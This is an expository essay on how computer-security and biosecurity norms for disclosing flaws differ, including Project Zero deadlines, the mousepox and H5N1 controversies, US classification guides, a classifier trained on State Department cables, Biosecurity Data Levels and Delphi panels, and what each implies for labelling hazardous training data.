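Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, turned the threat of publication into a fixed deadline of 90 days. Google Project Zero (2019) reported that one vendor's responses had become 40% faster over seven years and that another had doubled the regularity of its security updates. The team was reporting on its own policy, however, and other changes during that period may have contributed to the improvements. It had extended the deadline in only 10 of 2,103 cases. Vendors have sometimes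 objected to this strictness. In January 2015, Google published details of flaws in Microsoft software two days before Microsoft planned to release a fix. According to eWeek's *Software Flaw Disclosure Deadlines Raise Vendor-Researcher Tensions*, Microsoft's Chris Betz said the decision felt "less like principles and more like a 'gotcha'".

Disclosure deadlines still vary a lot. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors, generally allowed 120 days. In 2022 it cut this to 30 to 90 days for flaws that an earlier fix had failed to close, as TechTarget's *Zero Day Initiative launches new bug disclosure timelines* (2022) reports. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) sets no deadline by default.

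### Open biology and cautious biosecurity

Biologists have strong habits of openness too. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, cite a 1985 US policy that the products of basic research should remain unrestricted as far as possible. Funders increasingly require researchers to make their data public, and universities seldom grant tenure for work that researchers withhold from publication.

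The caution comes largely from biosecurity specialists, who worry about information hazards, the risks that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. In a standard example from 2001, Australian researchers who wanted to control mouse populations reported that a modified mousepox virus killed vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so the paper raised fears that someone could make a vaccine-resistant smallpox virus.

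Experts disagreed about almost every aspect of the case. The Australian government thought publication was safer, largely because another group might otherwise unknowingly make a dangerous virus. Some critics thought the information could only endanger the public. Scientists at the same institution said the result was predictable, so nobody should have attempted the experiment. Others welcomed the paper because it showed that a vaccine alone would not be enough and prompted work on drugs.

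The bird flu papers, on which the US biosecurity board reversed its advice in 2012, divided people in a similar way. In *Restricted Data on Influenza H5N1 Virus Transmission* (2012), virologists at Erasmus Medical Center wrote that they had worked completely openly and consulted international specialists for years. Zimmer (2011) explained that opponents of full publication feared the papers would give a weapon-maker a useful starting point, though they did not claim that a terrorist could simply copy the virus and start a pandemic.

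Part of this dispute is about which threat matters more. Lewis and colleagues suggest counting nature as one of the "bad actors". Publishing the bird flu results helps people who would misuse them, but withholding them makes it harder to monitor and control the natural virus. A virologist who expects the next pandemic to come from birds and a security specialist who expects it to come from a laboratory could therefore give opposite advice, though both want to prevent a pandemic.

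Lewis and colleagues do not favour secrecy in every case. In 2013, scientists reported what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin and withheld its genetic sequence because no antitoxin seemed to work. Withholding the sequence severely limited the number of groups that could develop a treatment. Other laboratories eventually received samples and found that an existing antitoxin worked. Warnings can also backfire. According to Lewis and colleagues, American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own programme.

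The fields also differ over how much a researcher should do to prove that a weakness exists. Computer security researchers often publish proofs of concept. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* advises people who find a weakness in the screening of DNA orders to take as few steps as possible towards creating a biological hazard. It warns that acquiring a controlled gene could be a crime, even for someone who wants to improve the screening.

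### Schneier's comparison with the bird flu papers

Schneier wrote his 2012 essay to offer virologists the lessons of computer security. He said he could not judge the danger of any particular biological result, but he did not expect secrecy to work:

- Security that depends on secrets is fragile, because nobody can make a secret private again after it leaks.
- Leaving out the details achieves little, because knowing that a result exists makes it much easier to reproduce.
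- Technical difficulty gives only temporary protection. Work that would earn a doctorate today may be a school science project in 20 years.
- Hackers can steal data from networked computers even if nobody publishes a paper.
- A national ban moves research abroad. When the US National Security Agency restricted cryptography research in the 1970s and 1980s, some of the work moved to Europe and Asia.

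These are good reasons to doubt that a secret will last, but they do not show that people are safer when it comes out. Cryptographers limit the harm from a leak by following Kerckhoffs' principle. They publish the method and keep only the key secret, because a user can easily change a key that leaks. People cannot change their immune systems in the same way. Schneier acknowledged that a flaw in every copy of Windows is not as bad as one that affects every person.

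Even a temporary secret can be valuable if somebody uses the time to prepare a defence. Schneier suggested that virologists might work with vaccine developers so that a vaccine and the research results come out together, though he admitted this would not be easy.

### Testing the case for openness

Peter Swire, a law professor, tried to explain why computer experts say there is "no security through obscurity" while soldiers say "loose lips sink ships". In the model of Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, the answer depends on how much disclosure helps each side:

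| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

Secrecy works best against a first attack. A hidden pit may catch the first intruder, but later ones will know where it is. Hackers can attack mass-market software repeatedly with little effort, so its secrets don't last long. Swire still thought secrecy would help more often than open-source advocates admitted.

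Swire posted the paper to a mailing list called Full Disclosure, where security experts were unimpressed. Aitel (2004) objected that analogies with the physical world fail because people notice when someone steals a chair but may not notice when someone hacks their computer. This is a fair point, and it means defenders often cannot tell whether attackers already know about a flaw. Fitzgerald (2004) thought Swire had oversimplified both camps. Swire called this critique thoughtful and took it to mean that the real dispute was about how much information should be proprietary.

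Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, compare fields and conclude that the case for openness is unusually strong for software. That case rests on four premises, which don't hold equally well for other kinds of flaw. One of their examples is a 2003 paper that showed how to work out a building's master key, which opens every door, from one ordinary key. The author came from computer security, and locksmiths accused him of being irresponsible.

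| Premise | Software flaw | Master-key locks | Pathogen finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders need the details | Yes, to write and check a fix | Most need only a warning | Some do |
| Attackers probably have them already | Often | Unclear | Less often |
| Publication forces a fix | Often | Mainly in new buildings | Not directly |
| Fixes spread quickly | Sometimes | No | Rarely |

A software vendor needs the details of a flaw to fix it, but a researcher can send them privately. Publication mainly helps everyone else, such as other researchers and customers who want to protect themselves before a fix arrives. Landlords with master-key locks need to know that the locks are unsafe, but the exact steps are more useful to a burglar. Pathogen findings vary more in how much their details help defenders. The bird flu details might help surveillance, and the toxin case shows that secrecy can delay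 the correction of a mistake. But knowing how to make a weapon may not help anyone defend against it. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that a blueprint for a centrifuge that enriches uranium for nuclear bombs does not help anyone build a better bunker.

**Attackers probably know about the flaws already.** Google (2015) claimed that advanced attackers often already know about the flaws it finds in high-profile software, because attackers invest far more in looking for them than defenders do. Scientific discoveries are usually harder to make than software flaws are to find. Even if a state programme already knows about a discovery, a lone attacker may not. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but could not have discovered it. Lewis and colleagues think it is safer to share an easily discovered hazard if the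 likely attackers are few and sophisticated than if they are numerous and unskilled.

Shevlane and Dafoe ask researchers to consider what they would want the whole field to do. They reject the argument, which researchers sometimes make, that publishing does no harm because someone else will soon publish the same thing. The same reasoning applies to filtering training data. If ten papers contain the same dangerous detail, an annotator who passes each one because the other nine exist will leave all ten in the data.

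Publication forces a fix only if somebody can fix the problem and would be embarrassed not to. A software vendor usually fits that description. A lock manufacturer can improve its next model, but the researcher who published the master-key flaw knew of no simple and completely effective remedy short of replacing the system. Computer hardware can also be hard to fix, and Project Zero allowed extra time for Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws. A natural virus has no vendor to embarrass. Publication can draw scientists to the problem, as the mousepox paper did, but it cannot guarantee that a solution exists, and HIV, for example, still has no vaccine.

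**Software fixes spread quickly.** A website's owner can protect every visitor at once by fixing the site, and many programs update themselves. By contrast, locks have to be replaced building by building, and a new vaccine has to reach people one at a time. Some software fixes still spread slowly, which has become a bigger problem since AI systems began finding flaws in large numbers.

### How AI has strained disclosure deadlines

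In August 2025, the main complaint about AI-written vulnerability reports was their quality, and Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2025) called poor ones the bane of disclosure programmes. It also described an experimental AI hacker that found five flaws in a set of deliberately weak systems, where a conventional scanner found nearly 100. Seven months later, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that a Claude model had found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as high-severity, almost a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025.

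A 90-day deadline makes sense if other people are unlikely to find the flaw in the meantime. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes three cases from 2026 that cast doubt on this and related assumptions. Himanshu Anand, a security analyst, reported a flaw that let customers of an online shop pay nothing, and learned that he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. He also used a language model to turn a published fix for React, a popular web framework, into a working attack in half an hour, which used to take experts days. In the third case, another researcher agreed with Linux distributors to keep a flaw secret for five days. Others who had found the same kind of flaw published it within hours, before any distributor had a fix ready.

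Three cases are too few to show how often this happens, but large organisations have reached the same conclusion. Since 2021, Project Zero had given vendors up to 90 days to fix a flaw and then 30 more for users to install the fix. In November 2026 it abolished the extra 30 days, according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026). The 90-day deadline will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Project Zero reasons that a fix already shows attackers where the flaw is, so withholding the details for another month gives users a false sense of security.

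Three days later, Anthropic announced that from January 2027 it would allow 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* contrasts this with the policy of Project Zero, which will not vary its deadline by severity because it says severity has no effect on how likely attackers are to find a flaw. Severity does affect how much harm an attacker could do, so the two teams may agree about the facts and still choose different deadlines.

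Critics doubt that vendors can keep up with shorter deadlines. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028* reports that vendors told Project Zero a sudden change could expose unfixed flaws, make them neglect worse flaws reported by others, or lead some of them to stop trying. In ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, the researcher Marcus Hutchins warns that software maintainers will eventually "burn out and give up".

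Anthropic's own figures give some support to this worry. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of fixes for 629 of them, or about 12%. Some of the reports were recent, and 3,225 had gone out without an independent check, so those may include false alarms. The share of real flaws with fixes could therefore be higher, though a fix protects only the people who install it.

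AI has made attackers more likely to find a flaw on their own, which strengthens the case for openness and for publishing early. It has also led to so many reports that fixing every flaw in time is harder, which weakens the case for openness. Security experts who weigh these changes differently could now disagree about documents they would have labelled alike in 2024.

### One document under both sets of habits

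Suppose annotators receive an invented note about Safeguard Z, which protects millions of people. The note says that Z fails under a certain condition, explains how to create that condition and reports a successful demonstration. It does not say what Z is or whether anyone has fixed it. Real documents are never this vague, but the missing facts leave annotators with little except their habits:

| Question | Typical security assumption | Typical biosecurity assumption |
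|---|---|---|
| Who knows already? | Skilled attackers | Very few people |
| What does the demonstration add? | Proof that the problem is real | More detail than a warning needs |
| What happens after publication? | Somebody fixes Z | Z may stay weak for years |
| Label | Not hazardous | Hazardous |

The labels should converge once the annotators know more about Z. If Z is a password check and every copy was fixed two years ago, both annotators can pass the note. If Z is the only vaccine against a deadly disease, both will probably flag it. If Z is a master-key lock, they may still disagree, as the computer researcher and the locksmiths did in 2003.

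Some of the disagreement may also come from treating the decision to filter a document out of training data as a decision about whether to publish it. Most documents in a training set are already public. Removing one does not hide the flaw from the vendor or make a fix less urgent, so the argument that publication forces a fix has no bearing on the label. A security researcher makes this mistake if he marks the note "not hazardous" because its author was right to publish it. The label should depend on whether Z is still weak and how much a model trained on the note could help an attacker. A biosecurity specialist can make the opposite mistake by flagging a note that she thinks nobody should have published, even though everyone has since replaced Z.

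The effect of field norms on labels is inferred here from what people in each field publish and argue. No one has measured it by comparing their labels. Saebo and colleagues recruited only security researchers, while Greene and colleagues recruited reviewers of dual-use biology and gave them different material, so a gap between the two studies' agreement figures could come from the tasks rather than from field norms.

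A developer could measure the effect by asking biologists and security researchers to label the same 100 abstract notes, first without any facts about fixes and then with them. If the gap between the groups closed in the second round, the likely cause would be different default assumptions, and the rubric could supply the missing facts. If the gap remained, the groups might define a hazard differently or accept different amounts of risk. The biologists should include virologists as well as biosecurity specialists, and the security researchers some who favour long deadlines, so that a disagreement within one field isn't mistaken for a difference between the two.

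## Government classification guides as a model for consistent labels

The two annotators who read the note on Safeguard Z disagreed because the rubric left gaps and each filled them from habit. The US government tries to prevent such disagreements when it decides which information is secret. A senior official makes the decision once and writes it in a classification guide, and everyone else applies the guide to new documents.

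### From one decision to many documents

The current rules come from *Executive Order 13526*, which President Obama signed in 2009 to create a uniform system across the government. An "original classification authority", an official with the power to decide that information is secret, judges how much harm its release could reasonably be expected to do. The level is Confidential if she expects damage to national security, Secret if she expects "serious damage" and Top Secret if she expects "exceptionally grave damage". In fiscal year 2024, 19 agencies reported a total of 1,661 of these officials, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). The office (ISOO) is part of the National Archives and inspects how agencies handle secrets.

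The official then records her decision in a guide. The guide has to name the official responsible and give, for each item of information, its classification level, the reason for it and the date or event that will end the secrecy. Far more people can use a guide than can write one, since staff with a security clearance can generally mark new documents that contain information someone has already classified. They are supposed to copy the earlier decision, even if they would have decided differently.

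A separate law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, covers nuclear weapons information. Data on how to design or make a nuclear weapon is called "born secret" because it is "Restricted Data" from the moment someone produces it, without an official having to decide that it is dangerous. It stays secret until the government decides to release it. A filter that removes every document on a listed topic works in much the same way, because it treats each one as hazardous until someone shows otherwise.

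### An invented guide entry

Suppose a guide covers Detector Q, an invented alarm that protects government buildings:

| Item | Level | Reason | Secret until |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Which buildings use Detector Q | Unclassified | None needed | Not applicable |
| 2. The temperature at which Detector Q fails | Secret | An intruder could wait for a cold night | 2036, or when the last Detector Q leaves service |

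An official has to mark three documents. The first, a press release, names a building that has just installed Detector Q, so it is unclassified under item 1. The second, an engineer's report, gives the temperature at which the alarm fails, so it is Secret under item 2. The official can make both decisions without knowing anything about alarms.

The third document is a work order to install a heater beside every Detector Q before winter. It gives no temperature, so an official who reads item 2 literally would leave it unclassified. A colleague who considers the reason for item 2 would mark it Secret, because an intruder could infer from the order that the alarm is less reliable in the cold. Since the guide supports both readings, they should ask the original authority, who could add a third item on whether cold affects the alarm at all. Every later work order of this kind would then get the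 same label.

### Whether guides produce consistency

Many guides lack required content. ISOO's inspectors reviewed nine in the 2024 fiscal year, from the Commerce Department, the State Department and DARPA, a military research agency. Eight fell short of at least one requirement. Two did not give a level for every item. Three lacked specific reasons or left too much of the decision to the reader, who then has to use the personal judgement a guide is meant to replace.

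A good guide has no effect if employees don't use it. One agency had a guide that met the rules, but none of the employees ISOO interviewed used it or even knew it existed.

Guides can also contradict one another. According to the White House, Obama's order was the first to require agencies to check that their guides were current and did not demand unnecessary secrecy. The National Coalition for History reports that during one such review the Navy set up a system to find differences among its many guides. A developer with separate rubrics for biology, chemistry and computer security would need to do the same, since a document about laboratory software could fall under two of them.

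ISOO examined 161 classified documents at five agencies and found errors or discrepancies in 34%, but this figure includes faults unrelated to the classification level. The most common was a missing list of sources, and others were a wrong duration or an incorrect line about who had classified the document. The inspectors also looked for documents marked too high or too low, but the report does not give a count.

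These inspections also don't show whether two officials would mark the same document the same way. Souza, Coelho and colleagues (2016) wrote in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets* that they had not seen any controlled experiment on how far officials agree about what to classify. The closest they found was the review of Hillary Clinton's emails from her time as secretary of state. Reviewers decided that 6.9% of the messages Clinton and her aides had sent through a private server contained classified information. But the review left out the messages that Clinton and her aides had kept on a secure system. In terms of the earlier table for annotators A and B, it covered only the documents that A did not flag, so kappa can't be calculated.

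Federal regulations (eCFR) require agencies to inspect samples of their own classification decisions and report the results every year, but the samples can leave out important documents. The Federation of American Scientists (2016) described a State Department audit which found that the department's survey had omitted classified documents from the Office of the Secretary. A labelling project would have a similar gap if it checked only the work of its junior annotators.

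### Why officials classify too much

Under the rules, officials are supposed to lean towards openness. President Clinton's 1995 order said that information "shall not be classified" if there was significant doubt about the need, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Classification Policy and Procedure*, and the current order has the same rule. But critics and officials agree that the government classifies too much. Lauren Harper, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, calls the problem rampant and says that administrations of both parties have exploited it. In his letter to the president, ISOO's director called over-classification a longstanding problem.

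The penalties help explain this. An official who releases a secret can lose her clearance or go to prison. The order also allows penalties for classifying information improperly, but that mistake is harder to notice because few people see the document. An unsure official therefore has good reason to choose the higher level, regardless of the rule about doubt.

Classifying too much also makes each label less informative. Souza and colleagues recount that President Nixon thought officials had used the "top secret" label so often that it had lost its meaning, and wanted a higher one. In 1974 the State Department created special designations for messages involving its most senior officials. Annotators could cause the same problem. If they mark half of all biology papers "hazardous", the developer will soon need another label for the most worrying ones.

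### How often the appeals panel disagrees

If an agency refuses a request to declassify a document, the requester can appeal, first to the agency and then to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel. The panel's members come from the State, Defense and Justice departments, the National Archives, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the White House national security staff. The CIA can join when a case involves CIA information.

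In the 2024 fiscal year the panel ruled on 33 documents:

| Decision | Documents | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Released in full | 20 | 140 |
| Released in part | 6 | 258 |
| Agency's decision upheld | 7 | 38 |

The panel therefore overruled the agency, at least partly, on 26 of 33 documents, or 79%. That rate can't be generalized to all classified documents, because people appeal only when they want a document badly enough and think they have a case. The need for secrecy can also change over time. In one appeal, the panel released in full papers from 1961 about American involvement in Laos. The papers may have deserved protection when officials wrote them, but the agency may still have been wrong to withhold them later.

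The panel is also slow. It had about 1,200 appeals waiting, and that year it decided 14, closed 44 as invalid or withdrawn, and received 34 new ones. At that rate the backlog would take about 50 years to clear. In the summer of 2026, ISOO announced new procedures for the panel, which it calls the "court of last resort" for declassification.

People inside the system can challenge a label too. The panel heard one such case that year, from someone at the National Security Agency. It upheld the agency's decision but told the agency to mark the individual portions of the information more precisely. When each paragraph has its own label, readers don't have to guess which parts of a document are secret, as they do when one label covers the whole document.

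### Training a classifier on officials' labels

Souza and colleagues, including the historian Matthew Connelly, tested whether software could learn to classify cables from officials' past decisions. They used 981,083 State Department cables from the 1970s that the government later released with their original markings. Many were marked "Limited Official Use" rather than Secret, Confidential or Unclassified. The software used the words in each cable and details such as the sender, recipient and subject. Training software on these markings is very close to training a filter on hazard labels, although secrecy markings also reflect diplomatic concerns unrelated to weapons.

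The results depended on where the researchers drew the line:

| Cables the software had to find | Share it found | Share of its flags that were correct | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any marking above Unclassified | 90% | 89% | 87% |
| Confidential or Secret | 78% | 84% | 87% |
| Secret only | 62% | 80% | 97% |
| Confidential or Secret, with Limited Official Use left out of the test | 92% | 93% | 93% |

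Souza and colleagues summarise the first row as finding 90% of classified cables with fewer than 11% false positives. The 11% is the share of flagged cables that were unclassified. The software wrongly flagged 19% of all unclassified cables, and this figure better indicates how much harmless text a filter would remove.

The third row has the highest accuracy but the lowest share of cables found. Like raw agreement, accuracy is misleading when one label is rare. Only 6.4% of the cables were Secret, so software that never flagged anything would have been right 93.6% of the time.

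Leaving out cables marked Limited Official Use made the rest much easier to classify. The other restricted levels were defined by expected damage, but this one was not, and Souza and colleagues think its vagueness made the cables hard to tell apart. That may be right, but the marking was also in the middle of the scale, and removing borderline cases makes almost any sorting task easier. A developer who reports a classifier's score only on clear examples will inflate it in the same way.

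The researchers then read cables on which the software and the official label disagreed. Hundreds of the unclassified cables that the software was most confident should be secret had the wrong marking in the database. The text of one, about Japanese sensitivity over American inspections of nuclear facilities, showed that it was originally Confidential. Other cables were Secret when they reached the State Department, which then forwarded them to another post as Unclassified. Experts with security clearances also picked out unclassified cables that they thought would have been highly sensitive at the time, including an informant's account of a kidnapping in Cyprus.

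The software also made real mistakes. A cable about hotel reservations for two visitors to Cairo looked harmless but was Secret, possibly because of what the visitors were there to do. The software could not have learned this from the text, and an annotator who sees a document without its context has the same problem.

Souza and colleagues conclude that no such software can be more accurate than the consistency of its data allows. This holds for its score on a test that uses the same labels. If officials' mistakes are scattered, software can still learn the usual pattern and be right where a label is wrong, as it was about the Japanese cable, but the test will count this as an error. Consistent mistakes are more dangerous because the software learns them and the test counts them as correct. Testing a biology filter on labels from the same source as its training examples has this weakness.

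The database was also missing the text of 22% of Secret cables, compared with 6.5% of those marked Unclassified or Limited Official Use. A filter's training examples could be incomplete in the same way if experts considered the most dangerous papers too risky to store.

A developer can copy the error check without much expert time by sending experts only the documents on which the classifier most confidently contradicts the label. This would miss any mistakes the classifier has learned, because its output would agree with the wrong label. Souza and colleagues also suggested that software could propose a classification level for each new document and let officials override it. The State Department has since started using AI to help decide which old cables to release, and had reviewed 450,000 this way by June 2024. ISOO's report does not give an error rate for these reviews.

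### What a developer could copy

A hazard guide would list items of information instead of asking annotators for an overall impression of each document. For the earlier example of Substance X, an entry might read:

| Item | Label | Reason | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to keep Substance X stable in transport, beyond what standard textbooks explain | Hazardous | X normally spoils before anyone can misuse it | In one year, or if a new method makes X easy to store |

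Experts would argue about the entry once, and annotators would then only have to decide whether a document contains the item. Several studies described earlier found that people agree more about what a text contains than about the harm it could do, so annotators should agree more often. But if the experts are wrong about Substance X, every annotator who follows the entry will make the same mistake.

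The written reason helps experts label documents that the entry does not quite cover, as it did with the heaters for Detector Q. A later expert can also check whether the reason still holds and remove the entry if it doesn't, for example if Substance X turns out to keep for years without special treatment.

Government guides are usually based on the assumption that secrets become less important with age. But a hazard can become more serious, so a hazard guide should set a review date for each label rather than an expiry date.

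Annotators should be able to challenge an entry, and people who did not write it should decide the challenge. The appeals panel's backlog is a good reason to set a deadline for those decisions. Annotators also need a way to report a danger that no entry mentions, because a guide covers only the dangers somebody has already thought of. Marking passages instead of whole documents would suit filters like the one from O'Brien and colleagues, which already scores each passage separately.

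Other features of the government's system are harder to copy. When an original authority classifies an item, her decision legally requires anyone with access to the item to protect it. A developer's senior expert can settle a label for one project but has no power over other developers or over the public websites where most training text comes from. The government can also demand clearances and yearly training from everyone who handles its secrets. A developer can ask something similar of its own annotators, but could find it hard to impose those requirements on a few outside specialists who work for several companies.

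Developers should not copy the incentive to classify too much, but it may appear anyway. If a missed hazard could end an annotator's contract while a false alarm has no consequences for her, she will flag anything doubtful. A developer can count both kinds of mistake when checking her work. If the developer wants a cautious filter, it can openly lower the filter's threshold, and the labels will still record what the annotators believe.

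Secrecy about the guide is a harder problem, because a list of dangerous details is useful to an attacker. The government faces the same problem with AI. In an executive order of June 2026, it asks developers to submit their most capable models for voluntary review before release, but the test for which models qualify is classified (Federal News Network, *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives*, 2026). In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) accepts that this stops adversaries from learning what the government can detect. But she points out that developers without a clearance may not know the criteria, and that outsiders cannot check whether officials apply them consistently. A developer could publish the structure of its hazard guide with harmless examples, and let an independent body inspect the actual entries.

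### Biosecurity Data Levels

In February 2026, the journal *Science* published a proposal for something like a classification guide for biology. Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026), in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, want to restrict a small share of the data that could teach an AI model to design dangerous viruses. The idea grew out of a conference for the 50th anniversary of the 1975 Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering, as two of the proposal's authors explain in an episode of the podcast *Scaling Laws* (2026). A companion paper by Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, sets out five Biosecurity Data Levels:

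| Level | What the data could teach a model | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below, which covers nearly all biological data | Open |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed and logged |
| 2 | Traits such as host range in viruses that could cause animal pandemics | Users with a verified identity |
| 3 | Traits such as transmissibility in viruses likely to infect people | Users with approval for a particular purpose |
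| 4 | How variants of likely pandemic viruses become more dangerous than natural ones | Users who pass screening first |

A scientist would propose a level before collecting any data, and a local or regional committee would check it within a guaranteed time. An independent board would write the rules, review the most worrying experiments and update the levels regularly. Scientists could appeal to a neutral body. Bloomfield and colleagues also want policymakers to lift the restrictions on a pathogen during a serious outbreak, when researchers need to share data quickly.

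They want rules that treat like cases alike and leave little room for local judgement, whereas research review committees have discretion. They criticise existing American policies for asking scientists whether a dangerous result is "reasonably anticipated", yet their own definitions of levels 1 to 4 all begin with data "reasonably anticipated" to teach a model something. They acknowledge that the definitions are preliminary and that the board would have to name specific virus families, types of data and quantities. Until it does, two committees could disagree about a level for the same reason they disagree about a project.

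Researchers can test the levels, which is an advantage over secrecy labels. Bloomfield and colleagues cite two biological AI models whose developers left out certain viral data. Both did worse on tasks involving viruses, and one improved after further training on some of the missing data. A similar test could show whether each level contains the data that matters most. The levels might fail, since some models already predict viral traits from genetic sequences without the laboratory measurements that the higher levels are meant to protect. A developer could also test a hazard guide by training small models with and without the documents that an entry covers.

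Jassi Pannu, one of the proposal's authors, told Axios that there is "no expert-backed guidance on which data poses meaningful risks" (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026). Some developers therefore make their best guess and leave viral data out. Pannu was talking about models that learn from genetic data, but developers of text filters face a similar problem. The proposal would not help them much, because it covers newly created datasets and most training text already exists. A lecture that explains a dangerous experiment would also fall under level 0, even if the experiment's data belonged in level 4.

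## Delphi panels and other structured ways to reach consensus

A hazard guide lets experts settle a disagreement once instead of document by document, but they still have to agree on each entry. In an ordinary meeting, the outcome can depend on who speaks first and who is most senior. The Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s, reduces these effects while still letting experts learn from one another.

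### How a Delphi study works

An organiser recruits the experts, writes the questions and decides in advance when the exercise will end. The rounds then go like this:

1. Each expert answers alone and gives reasons.
2. The organiser sends everyone a summary of the answers, usually the median, the spread and the main reasons, without names.
3. Each expert answers again and can keep or change the first answer. The organiser may ask anyone far from the rest to explain why.
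4. The organiser repeats steps 2 and 3 until the stopping rule applies.

Anonymity makes it harder for a famous professor to win by reputation, and it lets an expert change her mind without embarrassment. It works less well in a small field such as biosecurity, where people may recognise a colleague by a favourite argument. Feedback lets the experts learn things that only one of them knew.

The stopping rule prevents the organiser from adding rounds until the panel gives a convenient answer, or from stopping as soon as it does. The rule should depend on whether answers are still changing, not on whether they agree. If a panel has to continue until 80% agree, dissenters have a good reason to give in. Under a rule such as "stop after three rounds, or earlier if hardly anyone changes an answer", lasting disagreement is an acceptable result.

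The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a more recent variant that adds a discussion. According to Hemming, in *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation*, the organiser recruits a diverse group of experts, who each investigate the problem independently and give a private first estimate. The organiser combines these estimates and shows the experts the results. A facilitator then leads the discussion, after which each expert gives a second estimate anonymously, and the organiser combines those.

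In a discussion, an expert can ask what a colleague means instead of guessing from a summary. But everyone also learns who holds which view, so some of the social pressure returns. Experts then give their second estimates privately, which limits this pressure because nobody has to back down in front of the others.

### Five experts rate one document twice

Suppose five experts rate an invented note on Organism Y from 0 (no help to a trained worker) to 10 (removes the last obstacle). Four of them see mostly textbook material. Expert E notices a sentence that explains why an earlier method kept failing. The table shows two ways the second round could go:

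| Expert | First round | Second round, after reading E's reason | Second round, after seeing only the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| E | 9 | 9 | 4 |
| Median | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| Average gap between two experts | 3.0 | 2.6 | 0.4 |

The panel that saw only the median did much better by the measure in the last row, but it reached agreement by discarding the only important thing any of its members had noticed. The other panel still disagrees because C thinks the sentence repeats a well-known review article, which somebody can check.

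The direction of movement helps to tell the two cases apart. An expert who is only conforming to the group moves closer to the median, as E does in the last column. A, B and D moved away from the first-round median after reading E's reason, so conformity can't explain their changes. Movement towards the median is harder to interpret, because E could also have lowered her rating for a good reason, such as learning that the sentence was in every textbook.

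The organiser should therefore ask everyone who changes a rating why. The answers can help show whether they noticed something in the document, such as a paragraph they had missed, or changed the rating only because it differed from the others. People don't always know or admit their reasons, so an experiment would be more reliable. The organiser could show some experts the reasons without the ratings, others the ratings without the reasons, and a third group neither. The third group is necessary because extreme ratings, some of which are partly the result of careless reading, tend to become less extreme when people rate again, even without feedback. With only five experts, the organiser could vary the feedback from document to document instead.

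An expert can reasonably move her rating towards the average, since if four competent colleagues disagree with her, that is some evidence that she is wrong. But if everyone adjusts in this way, the second-round ratings no longer show how unsure the group was, so a developer should keep the first-round ratings as well.

Agreement can also rise because participants drop out. If E leaves after the first round, the ratings run from 2 to 4 instead of 2 to 9, even though nobody has changed their mind. Delphi studies often lose many participants between rounds, so organisers should compare the rounds using only the people who completed both.

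### Structured scoring in two horizon scans

A horizon scan is a systematic search for developments that may become important later. *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* (Wintle, Boehm and colleagues, 2017) describes one with 27 participants from Britain and the United States. Each submitted two to five issues, leaving 70 after the organisers merged duplicates. Participants anonymously scored each issue from 1 to 1,000 for its suitability, which combined plausibility, novelty and potential impact on society. They then discussed a shortlist of 34 issues at a workshop and privately scored them again. One of the 20 issues on the final list was that what an organism can do indicates its risk better than whether it appears on a list of dangerous organisms.

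Agreement in the first round was low. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement between rankings to 1 for identical ones, was 0.150. Wintle and colleagues call this "substantial" and highly significant, and chance would indeed almost never produce it across 70 issues. But statistical significance doesn't make it strong agreement. For *m* participants, W converts into the average correlation between two people's rankings:

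average correlation = (mW − 1) / (m − 1)

The paper mentions 210 pairs of participants, which implies that the analysis used 21 people's scores. The average correlation is then (21 × 0.150 − 1) / 20, or about 0.11, so one participant's ranking was almost useless for predicting another's. The use of a single score may partly explain the weak agreement. An issue that everyone considers plausible will still divide a panel if half its members have heard of it before. Hazard labels can conflict in a similar way when annotators answer different questions.

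Parts of the design would be useful for a hazard guide. The organisers noticed that broad topics usually outscore specific ones, so they circulated an example, dual-use research, at five levels of detail and asked for issues at about the middle level. A panel comparing "growing viruses" with one narrow laboratory detail would have the same problem. Before the workshop, two or three people looked into each shortlisted issue. They were generally neither experts on the topic nor the people who had submitted it, so the discussion didn't depend only on the issue's supporters. Participants could also rescue an issue about to be eliminated, and they saved two from the first cut.

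Their scoring method would be less suitable for hazard labels. To compare strict and generous scorers, the organisers converted each score to a Z score:

Z = (score − that person's average) / that person's standard deviation

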